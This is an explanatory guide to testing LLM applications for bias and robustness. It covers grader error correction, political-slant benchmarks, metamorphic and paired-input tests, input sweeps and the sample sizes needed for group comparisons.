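Yagubyan also made the test difficult by deliberately choosing pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the graders scored them separately. Graders forced to choose between nearly equal answers will give unstable verdicts, and a builder can avoid much of this problem by asking whether each answer meets a specific criterion. Both graders are small, outdated models from one company. The study is therefore more useful as evidence that builders should test the wording of their grading prompts than as an estimate of how often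 current graders change their verdicts.

Repeating the grading can help. The majority verdict from 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average, but for the less stable half of the tasks, even 50 runs were too few to reach that level. Repetition also can't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time.

One such mistake is failing to apply the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations and reversed the grading criterion while leaving the answer unchanged. The verdict should also have reversed, but did so for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. The test may overstate the problem, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, a reply that never mentions seeing a doctor neither recommends it nor advises against it. A small model also wrote the reversed criteria, although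 the researchers checked some by hand. A builder can run a more reliable version by reversing a few criteria that have only two possible results, such as whether the reply mentions the 14-day limit.

### The Singapore Airlines search assistant

The search assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website answers travel questions using the airline's own documents. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the firm's independent test of the assistant, conducted with the airline and IMDA. After considering five kinds of risk, including biased and offensive output, and the safeguards already in place, the testers focused on wrong or incomplete answers, which could mislead travellers about matters such as entry requirements.

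The test set had 2,800 questions. A language model generated about two-thirds of them, and the rest were questions from the airline's internal tests, altered with synonyms and misspellings. Those internal questions came from the airline's business units, so the set may still have missed questions that travellers ask.

There were two criteria: the answer had to contain all the information in the reference answer, and nothing else. A language model split both answers into separate claims. Another step used a language model as the grader, checking whether the reference supported each claim in the assistant's answer (precision) and whether the assistant's answer included each claim in the reference (recall). Resaro combined the two in an F1 score:

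F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer says that travellers need a visa and a passport valid for at least six months, and the assistant mentions only the visa. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 score is 67%. The missing claim could prevent someone from travelling, but the score would be the same if the assistant had left out something trivial. Resaro suggests weighting claims by importance in future tests.

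The testers then examined the parts of the application, measuring whether the search step found the necessary documents, whether it also returned irrelevant ones, and whether the retrieved documents supported the final answer. They ran both stages on the original and altered questions.

Resaro publishes no scores for the assistant. It mentions a recall of 0.95 only to illustrate how to read the measure. The case is therefore useful as a description of a method, but it can't show how well the assistant worked. Resaro proposes running each question several times in future, since answers vary. IMDA mentions that domain experts reviewed results, but neither organisation reports how often the language-model grader accepted a wrong claim or rejected a correct one. Without those error rates, even a published score would be hard to interpret.

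### Checking the grader against people

To measure a grader's errors, the builder needs answers that people have also graded. These people should apply the same rubric without seeing the grader's verdicts, and settle their disagreements before anyone compares their grades with the grader's. The builder can then calculate the grader's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers it fails).

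Overall agreement with human labels can be misleading. If 95% of the answers are good, a grader that passes everything matches the human labels 95% of the time but catches none of the bad answers, so its specificity is zero. The labelled sample therefore needs enough bad answers to measure specificity. One way to find them is to sample separately from the answers the grader passed and those it failed, then weight the two samples by how common each verdict is.

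The grader's errors affect the pass rate in a predictable way. It passes most of the good answers and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

observed rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

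*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for language-model graders and shows that the uncorrected rate can err in either direction. If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the uncorrected rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are good and too low when more than 75% are.

The denominator measures how well the grader separates good answers from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. As it approaches 0, small errors in the other numbers greatly change the result, so no correction can make up for a very poor grader.

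In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 pairs labelled similar (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 labelled dissimilar (96.8% specificity). If it had called 10% of a large set similar, the estimated share of similar pairs, corrected for the model's errors, would be (0.100 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 8%.

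The researchers applied these error rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs in which humans had written both reviews, although the labelled sample contained no such pairs. They acknowledge that their assumption of equal error rates is untested. This assumption matters a great deal for tests of bias.

### How a grader can create bias

Suppose an application gives good answers to 80% of the questions from each of two groups, A and B. The grader passes 95% of the good answers for both groups. It fails 90% of the bad answers given to group A but only 60% of those given to group B. This could happen if group B writes in a language that the grader handles less well.

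The observed pass rates are:

Group A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78%

Group B: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 84%

The application appears to serve group B better, although it serves both groups equally well. Grading errors can also hide a real difference. If only 70% of group B's answers were good, its observed rate would be 78.5%, almost the same as group A's 78%. Group B would be getting worse service, but the grader would miss bad answers given to that group.

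Applying the correction separately to each group recovers the true rates:

Group A: (0.78 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 80%

Group B: (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 80%

A builder might check the grader only once, on a mixture of both groups, to save money. If the groups are the same size, this gives a specificity of 75%. Correcting both groups' rates with that figure gives about 76% for group A and 84% for group B, which widens the false gap from 6 points to almost 9.

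*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found an even larger distortion in real data from two models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two groups of users.

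This grader was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. Separate corrections with the same formula gave an interval too wide to be useful. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader's verdicts only to refine the estimate, got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. Fiedler advises weakening the conclusion when a grader is this poor, instead of looking for the method with the most convenient result.

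Separate checks need many labels. In the example with groups A and B, suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad answers for each group. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 4 points for group A and 7 for group B, no matter how many more answers the grader scores. The margin on the gap between the groups would be about 8 points. A builder who needs to detect a smaller gap may do better to improve the grader first.

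Another check is to hide the group from the grader. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares models' responses to international conflicts when two countries swap places in the prompt. Two graders score the pairs and then rescore some of them with the countries' identities masked. If the scores change, the names may have influenced the grader. Masking works less well when the responses contain other clues to the group, and it can't hide a language or dialect.

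### Political slant

Political slant is hard to measure without grading the text of the replies. A chatbot can give each side replies of equal length but provide evidence for one and vague remarks for the other. It can also state only facts and still leave out one side's best arguments.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. Its rubric covered five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without a good reason.

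The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. All of the models did well on neutral or mildly slanted questions and worse on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also wrote ideal answers to guide the rubric and check the grader. Even these didn't score zero, so a low score partly reflects how strict the rubric is.

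OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 500 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 5% of the political ones. A builder whose application answers questions about public policy would need to know the rate of bias among political responses.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing positions, such as essays for and against a policy. There were 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed whether the two responses had similar depth, engagement and evidence. These are the shares of pairs that it rated even-handed:

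| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison wasn't entirely equal, since the Claude, Grok and Llama models had their usual system prompts and the other two had none. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. Anthropic recorded refusals and mentions of opposing views separately, because a model could treat both sides equally by refusing both requests or by writing two equally one-sided essays.

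Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by comparing it with other models. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual verdicts about even-handedness and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, because two models can share a mistake. High agreement can also occur by chance, since two graders that each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time.

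Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreement between the Claude and GPT-5 graders. The GPT-5 grader sometimes passed pairs in which one response was polite but never did what the user had asked, or in which one side had clearly better arguments. The Claude grader failed these pairs. The gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4. The rubric apparently left "even-handed" open to interpretation, and a builder could reduce this ambiguity by stating whether a vague response counts as help.

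*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) extended Anthropic's method to 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. The main grader, Gemini 3 Flash, rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change had the most uneven pairs, and the imbalance ran in the same direction in all 11 models. An uneven pair isn't always a fault, since the evidence may favour one side, but a builder can't remove a pattern that all the models share by switching from one of them to another.

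Three graders from different developers scored the same pairs, and the share they rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, so the most lenient grader found only about a fifth as many uneven pairs as the strictest. They still agreed on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured. A builder can trust that kind of pattern more than any single pass rate.

The researchers also measured where each model's neutral writing fell between its own arguments for and against a position. The language of the prompt accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. Most of the language effect came from particular combinations of language and topic, so one adjustment per language would not fix it. The study used only one set of translations, so the translators' wording could explain part of the effect. A company that serves customers in several languages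 should still test each language on the topics its customers raise.

Other recent tests rank models in contradictory ways. The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that most of them leaned left. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and gave both sides in 93% of cases. The Post limited answers to 30 words, according to Ainauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. The company Vetto ranked the same Gemini model last of five after grading conversations of 26 to 30 messages. A model may summarise both sides well and still give way to a user who keeps pushing for one of them.

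Some tests combine bias with other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. The 90% figure doesn't show how many answers were biased, so a builder would need a separate result for each criterion to know what to fix.

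People's impressions are also evidence. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Such ratings show whether users are likely to trust an application, but people can perceive an accurate answer as slanted because they dislike its content.

To adapt the paired method to the screening assistant, a tester could create two versions of the same CV, one listing volunteer work for a left-wing party and the other for a right-wing party. The language model used as a grader would then compare the assistant's written summaries, which might describe one applicant as "committed" and the other as "partisan". The tester can replace the parties' names with neutral labels before grading, and have supporters of each party grade a sample to see whether they agree with the grader.

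## Varying wording, format and situation across many inputs

Writing a rubric or a correct answer for every test case takes time, which limits how many inputs a tester can cover. Real users differ in spelling, layout, language and circumstances in far more ways than 200 test cases can represent. Some tests avoid this limit because they need no answer key and check only whether two outputs relate to each other as they should.

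### Testing a relation instead of an answer

A tester may not know whether an applicant deserves an interview, but correcting a misspelt hobby in the CV should not change the AI's decision. Checking whether outputs are related in the expected way is called metamorphic testing, and the expected relationship is a metamorphic relation. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* that this method suits programs whose correct output is hard to determine.

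A paired-input test is one example, since it expects the same decision after a change of name. Here are three other relations for the screening assistant:

| Change to the CV | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Misspell two words in the section on hobbies | The decision stays the same |
| List the same skills in a different order | The decision stays the same |
| Remove the licence that a nursing job requires | "Interview" becomes "do not interview", and a rejection stays a rejection |

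The licence test is needed because an assistant that answered "interview" for everyone would pass the other two. An assistant that rejected everyone would pass all three, so the tester should also check that it accepts some of the original CVs. The three tests can't detect a consistent mistake. If the assistant overlooks foreign nursing licences, it will do so whether or not the CV has spelling errors. Some decisions will also change because of ordinary variation between runs, so the tester has to rerun the unchanged CV too.

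A reworded question must also keep its original meaning. Salimian and colleagues took 385 questions that invite a stereotype, such as whether men or women are lazier, and rewrote each in six ways, such as swapping the order of the groups or calling the question hypothetical. A language model then rejected any rewrite that had changed the meaning. In a sample of 534 rewrites, it rejected 41 (7.7%), mostly ones that had reversed the attribute, such as changing "support Hitler" to "don't condemn Hitler".

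The rewrites significantly changed the share of unbiased answers in 14 of the 36 combinations of model and rewrite, before any correction for the number of comparisons, and 13 of those changes were for the worse. Putting a loosely related sentence in front of the question had the largest effect, cutting Llama 3.1 8B's share from 61.3% to 33.8%. But framing the question as academic curiosity raised GPT-4o mini's share from 49.1% to 56.9%, and swapping the groups made no significant difference to any model's share. The share can stay the same when individual answers change in opposite directions, so testers should count the individual violations too. All six models were small or are now old.

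### Planning an input sweep

An input sweep is a planned run through many combinations of input features. For the screening assistant, a tester might choose five features with four values each:

| Feature | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Fluent | Second-language | Dialect | Full of typos |
| Layout | Plain text | Bullet points | Two columns | Table |
| Job | Nurse | Receptionist | Warehouse worker | Software engineer |
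| Career | Continuous | One-year gap | Change of field | Entirely abroad |
| Length | Half a page | One page | Three pages | Eight pages |

Five factors with four values each make 1,024 combinations. Running them all may be affordable, but paying people to read the results usually isn't. Fortunately, many faults depend on only one or two values. For example, the assistant might misread dates in two-column CVs, or penalise career gaps only in nurses' CVs.

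Sixteen cases are enough to include every pair of values. In the grid below, each cell is one CV, and its three digits give the values for job, career and length:

| | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 | Layout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
| English 2 | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
| English 3 | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| English 4 | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

Cell 412, for example, is a one-page, two-column CV written in second-language English by a software engineer with a continuous career. The five features form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 combinations to cover. Each CV covers 10 of them, so the test needs at least 16 CVs, and with 16 every combination appears exactly once.

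Pairwise coverage misses many faults that need three values together. The grid contains 160 of the 640 possible triples, so if the assistant fails only on two-column CVs from nurses with a career gap, a grid like this has a one in four chance of including that combination. A similar arrangement of 64 cases would cover every triple. Because each pair appears only once, the tester can also miss a fault that occurs only in some runs, unless they repeat each case. When a case fails, the tester has to change one feature at a time to find the cause.

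The bigger gap comes from features missing from the list. If nobody thinks of scanned CVs with missing characters, no combination of these five features will test them.

A sweep combines well with metamorphic relations. The tester can misspell a hobby, reorder the skills and remove a required qualification in each of the 16 CVs, then check all the results without labelling any CV as qualified or unqualified.

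### How much does wording matter?

Researchers disagree about how sensitive models are to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that made the same request in different words or answer formats. When they scored Gemma 2 the conventional way, by the probability it gave each listed answer rather than by what it wrote, its accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template.

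When another language model judged whether the written answer was correct, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to about half a point. Rankings of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A carefully written fixed rule could also work well. On a mathematics benchmark, where the scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings hardly depended on the template under either method.

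However, individual answers can change even when the average stays steady. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of the hardest science questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The models always picked the most likely next token, so deliberate random sampling can't explain these changes.

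Rigid scoring can also be a fault in the application, if its code misreads a reworded answer. A builder should therefore score the decision the code produces and separately check whether it matches what the model's text meant.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion and calls models' unpredictability unacceptable in medicine. The study put medical exam questions to GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, with 100 samples for each condition. The rate of valid responses was 98.1% to 99.4% with the original wording, 95.7% to 96.3% when synonyms replaced medical terms, and 93.2% to 94.8% when the sentences were restructured.

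This is weak evidence about current applications. The models are old, and ClinicalBERT and BioBERT weren't designed to write answers. Figures such as 99.23% can't be simple counts out of 100, so it is unclear what they measure. Some of the substitutions also change the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". In one example, the model gives the right diagnosis but mislabels its structured answer, the kind of error that rigid scoring exaggerates.

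A comparison with doctors gives a stronger reason for concern. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models and ten physicians whether patients could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the cases, swapping or removing the patient's gender, or making the tone more colourful or more uncertain. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians did (90.5%). With the colourful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

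A rewrite might have changed the clinical meaning of a case, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice had stayed the same. They also compared each rewrite directly with its original. Averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Llama 3.3 70B lost 3.5 and MedGemma lost 1.3, while Qwen and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 13.0 and 14.2. The physicians gained 0.8 points, but this is less informative than the models' losses because choosing cases where the physicians' advice was stable made a small change almost inevitable. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may be steadier.

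Some changes to the input can affect people more than models. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes in gender and style affected models more than clinicians, but model-written summaries of the cases shifted the clinicians' decisions and not the models'.

The two studies disagree partly because they varied different kinds of wording. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions, which a builder can write once and leave alone, while Gourabathina and colleagues varied the patient's description, which no builder controls. If the screening assistant always uses the same instructions, most of the sweep should vary the CVs.

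### When groups write differently

Sensitivity to wording becomes a form of bias when some groups are more likely to use the wording that causes errors. Suppose the assistant wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants who write fluent English and 15% of those who write second-language English. If 10% of group A and 60% of group B write second-language English, the assistant wrongly rejects 6% of group A's qualified applicants and 11% of group B's. This gap can arise without the assistant inferring anyone's group, and a name-swap test would not detect it.

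In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) measured how limited English in requests for writing help affects models' replies. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at various levels of skill. They scored the translations from 1 to 4 on qualities such as content, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (including spelling and punctuation), then gave 5,000 prompts to 34 open-weight models. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses.

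The overall quality of the replies fell too. Each one-point drop in one of the prompt's qualities was associated with a drop of 0.04 to 0.14 points in reply quality, on a five-point scale. Going from the best to the worst level of a single quality would therefore correspond to a drop of 0.12 to 0.42 points, and a weak writer may score badly on several qualities at once. For comparison, making a model ten times larger raised reply quality by about 0.21 points.

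Missing information may explain some of this. A prompt with poor content develops its ideas less, so even a perfect assistant would have less to work with. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for keeping the original meaning, so some details may have been lost. Among prompts with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better replies, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones. There is fairly good evidence of an overall disadvantage, but weaker evidence about its exact cause.

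*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing errors on the keyboard layouts of different languages and found that robustness varied substantially between languages and scripts, so passing a typo test in English doesn't guarantee good results in German or Russian. The amount of noise also needs a limit. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) combined typos with imitation second-language English, up to a deliberately severe typo rate of 0.7, and notes that some of the lost performance may come from prompts that no longer contain a recoverable question. A tester can check for this by asking a few people to work out what each noisy message means and dropping any they can't understand.

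To separate the effect of dialect from that of noisy text, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compares dialect text with standard German in which each word had a 50% chance of being damaged. A model that treats the two alike may just be reacting to unfamiliar spelling, but if it treats the dialect worse, something about the dialect itself is probably responsible.

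A change in wording may affect how an answer is written without affecting its accuracy. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models gave simpler, more readable explanations when the question was in African American English. Some users might welcome that, but others would get less detail than they asked for. The builder has to decide whether the reading level should stay the same across dialects and, if so, test it separately from accuracy.

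The same wording can also affect an application's output more for one group than for another. In an earlier study, *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed non-clinical details in patients' messages. MIT News reported that these changes were more likely to alter the advice for female patients, and that more women were wrongly told not to seek care. To find this fault, a tester has to vary the wording and the group in combination. For instance, writing a man's and a woman's version of each of the 16 CVs in the sweep would make 32 CVs.

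### Having a model write the inputs

Writing thousands of varied inputs by hand is impractical, so testers increasingly use language models, and then need a clear record of what each test was supposed to show. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) adapts an international software-testing standard for this purpose. Its framework, CAFFE, specifies each test case by the purpose of the request, any earlier conversation, the pair of prompts, the fairness threshold and the model's version and settings. It then generates the prompts and compares the two responses. CAFFE tests the model alone, so a builder would need to add the system prompt and the rest of the application.

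The record is more useful than the published failure rates, because those rates depend heavily on how similarity is measured. CAFFE counts a pair of responses as a failure if their similarity falls below a threshold, set at 0.9 in the main experiments. GPT-4o mini failed 75% of 10,858 pairs under one similarity measure, while under another the failure rate never went above about 6%. Parziale and colleagues chose the measure that found the most failures, which makes sense only if most of the differences are faults.

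Many of the differences between paired answers probably aren't unfair. One pair of prompts asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men. Good answers to those two questions should differ, so it is a mistake to count a difference as a failure. The researchers acknowledge that different wording isn't always unfair, but they report no comparison with repeated runs of the same prompt. *SCOPE* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) describes the companion dataset, which contains 120,640 pairs of this kind. A builder could reuse them after removing the questions whose answers should depend on the group.

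*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for generating CVs. A language model first writes CVs with no personal details, some suitable for the job and some not. It then adds details such as gender, age, distance from work, languages and disability, under instructions not to change the qualifications. Including unsuitable candidates is important because a test with only suitable ones might not reveal that a system raises the score of everyone with a certain characteristic.

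The researchers recommend using one family of models to write the CVs and another to score them. A model may give higher scores to text in its own style, so if it scores CVs it wrote, the tester can't separate the effect of the style from the effect of the applicant's details. Their example doesn't test this advice because it ranks candidates with an embedding model. This kind of model turns each text into a list of numbers, which are used to measure how close a CV is to the job description.

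The example covered five jobs, 100 base candidates and nine sets of personal details. Of 90 checks, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. One of the four concerned the CVs with no added details, so identity can't have caused it. Most versions changed several details at once, which makes any effect hard to trace to any one of them. The version whose rank changed most, for example, described an older woman with a disability.

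The method checks that qualifications stayed the same by comparing the ranking model's scores before and after the personal details are added. The bias test uses the same difference, so a large gap could mean either that the CV got worse or that the ranking model is biased. It would be better to have a person, or a program that extracts the listed qualifications, compare the two CVs directly.

### Searching for failures

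A search can find problems that a planned sweep misses, because it uses earlier results to choose the next inputs. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) uses a search to build a benchmark called CAB. A generator model writes versions of a question that differ in a personal characteristic, such as whether a man or a woman is asking for help with a contract. A target model answers each version three times, and a judge model scores the differences between the answers. The search keeps the questions that produce the most bias, rewrites others, and puts more effort into topics where it has found bias, while reserving part of its budget for new topics.

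The judge rates bias, relevance and acknowledgment from 1 to 5, and records whether the model refused to answer one of the groups (0 or 1). These ratings give each question a score:

score = bias × (6 − relevance)/5 × (6 − acknowledgment)/5 × (1 − 0.5 × refusal)

A strongly biased pair of answers might get 4 for bias, 1 for relevance and 1 for acknowledgment, with no refusal, for an overall score of 4. If the model had openly discussed the bias and got 5 for acknowledgment, the overall score would be only 0.8. This scoring keeps the search from collecting questions where different answers are appropriate, or where the model merely describes a stereotype.

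After people removed unsuitable questions, 407 remained. In one of them, a company founder asks for an email proposing how to divide the shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for a male founder but an equal split for a female one. More than 65% of the questions about sex produced a biased answer from at least one of nine models.

That figure may sound worse than it is, because each question had nine chances to produce a biased answer. If the models failed independently, a failure rate of 11% for each would be enough to produce it. The average bias scores were between 1.41 and 1.95, on a scale where 1 means no bias. When names replaced the explicit labels, the combined scores fell by about 40%. Among the models, which date from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the least bias.

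No search of this kind can show how common a failure is. An application's overall failure rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs:

overall failure rate = sum over all kinds of input of (share of inputs × failure rate for that kind)

The search looks for inputs with a high failure rate and ignores how common those inputs are. Suppose it finds that 60% of requests to divide company shares get a biased answer. It would return the same result whether such requests make up one message in 100, so that the bias affects 0.6% of all messages, or one in 100,000, so that it affects 0.0006%. Staab and colleagues themselves note that earlier studies found limited bias in average conversations.

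A planned sweep has the same limitation. If the screening assistant fails on every two-column CV, it fails four of the 16 cases in the grid, or 25%. But if 2% of applicants send two-column CVs, the fault affects only that 2%. To estimate how common failures are, the tester must either use a random sample of real inputs or weight the results by how often each kind of input occurs.

Searches also tend to select questions that elicited bias partly by chance, so the same questions usually elicit less bias on a second run. CAB reduces this problem by using six smaller models for the search and different models for the final test. A company that searches its own application can rerun each failed question before counting it as a failure.

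Confirmed failures make good permanent test cases, but once someone has fixed the application, the tester also needs new ones. Salimian and colleagues retrained models on rewritten questions, and the rate of safe responses rose from 54.7% to more than 88.9%. The training and test questions were different, but the researchers had rewritten both in the same six ways, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of rewriting.

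### Conversations and simulated users

An application that answers well at first may still answer badly later in a conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's contrasting results in short and long political tests may be an example, although those tests also differed in other ways.

Metamorphic relations also apply to conversations. The shop's chatbot should give the same final answer whether a customer provides all the facts about a refund in one message or spreads them over three. If the customer first says they bought the headphones last week and then corrects this to five weeks ago, the answer should change, because the return period is 14 days. Asking about the refund again after several unrelated questions should not change the answer.

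The number of possible conversations grows quickly with the number of turns. Four possible user messages at each of five turns make 1,024 conversations. A fixed script also stops making sense when the chatbot asks a question that the script doesn't answer. Testers can instead have a language model play the customer, giving it a goal, some facts and a writing style.

Little direct evidence shows that such simulated users behave like real ones. Zhou and colleagues tested only the first message of each conversation, partly because realistic simulation over several turns remains difficult. They also found no ready-made dataset for testing how a user's English affects longer conversations. Testing only the first message misses the extra time a person has to spend correcting a worse first answer. Parziale and colleagues likewise started every CAFFE test with no earlier messages.

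Even single simulated messages can differ from real ones. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) used software that adds a dialect's grammatical features at set probabilities. Real speakers may use those features differently and make mistakes that the software doesn't reproduce. In the hiring study by Castleman and colleagues, CVs based on real ones were also harder for models than synthetic ones, so a test with simulated users could easily make an application look better than it is.

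A builder who has some real conversations can check whether simulated ones resemble them. They can take 200 real conversations, have a model simulate 200 more with the same goals, and compare message length, spelling mistakes and how often users leave out a necessary fact. Comparing failure rates is more important. If the chatbot fails in 3% of the simulated conversations and 9% of the real ones, the simulation is probably missing something that causes failures. Reading the real failures may show what it is, and the builder can then add it to the sweep.

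## What a finite number of tests can establish

In the earlier comparison, the chatbot failed in only 6 of 200 simulated conversations (3%) and 18 of 200 real ones (9%). The gap is 6 percentage points, but another 400 conversations would give a somewhat different gap. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the builder can't tell from these data whether the simulation understates the failure rate by a little or a lot.

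*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts the standard formulas for confidence intervals to language model tests, treating the test cases as a random sample from a much larger set. If an application passes a share *p* of *n* independent cases, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the interval extends about two standard errors on either side of *p*. An application that passes 180 of 200 cases has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so its true pass rate could be from about 86% to 94%.

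### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the screening assistant selects 50% of men and 40% of women. Before testing, the builder can work out how many CVs it would take to detect that gap. They first choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, usually 5%, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap that really exists, usually 80%. For selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed in each group is then:

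*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the choices of 5% and 80%. For rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives about 385 cases per group. For 50% and 45% it gives about 1,560, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

IMDA's suggested minimums, 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, are far smaller. They are meant for covering a topic, not for comparing groups, but a builder could easily reuse the same test set for both. This is what different totals can detect when one group's selection rate is 50% and the other's is lower:

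| Total cases, split equally | Smallest gap detected with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 points | 11% |
| 200 | 19 points | 30% |
| 770 | 10 points | 80% |
| 3,120 | 5 points | Over 99% |

With 200 cases, 100 per group, the test would miss a true 10-point gap about 70% of the time. A measured gap has to reach about 14 points to count as statistically significant, so every test that detected the true gap would overestimate it.

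### Getting more from each case

Pairing can cut these numbers a lot. Two separate groups of CVs differ in quality by chance, which makes a gap in selection rates harder to see. In a paired-input test, both versions of a CV have the same quality, so this source of noise drops out. For yes-or-no decisions, the number of pairs needed is:

*n* = 7.85 × (flip rate − gap²) / gap²

If the assistant accepts only the man's version in 12% of pairs and only the woman's in 2%, the flip rate is 14% and the gap is 10 points. About 102 pairs are enough to detect that gap, which is 204 runs instead of the 770 needed without pairing. Pairing reduces the number of runs this much only if the two decisions usually agree. If they were unrelated, half the pairs would flip and the test would need 385 pairs, which is also 770 runs.

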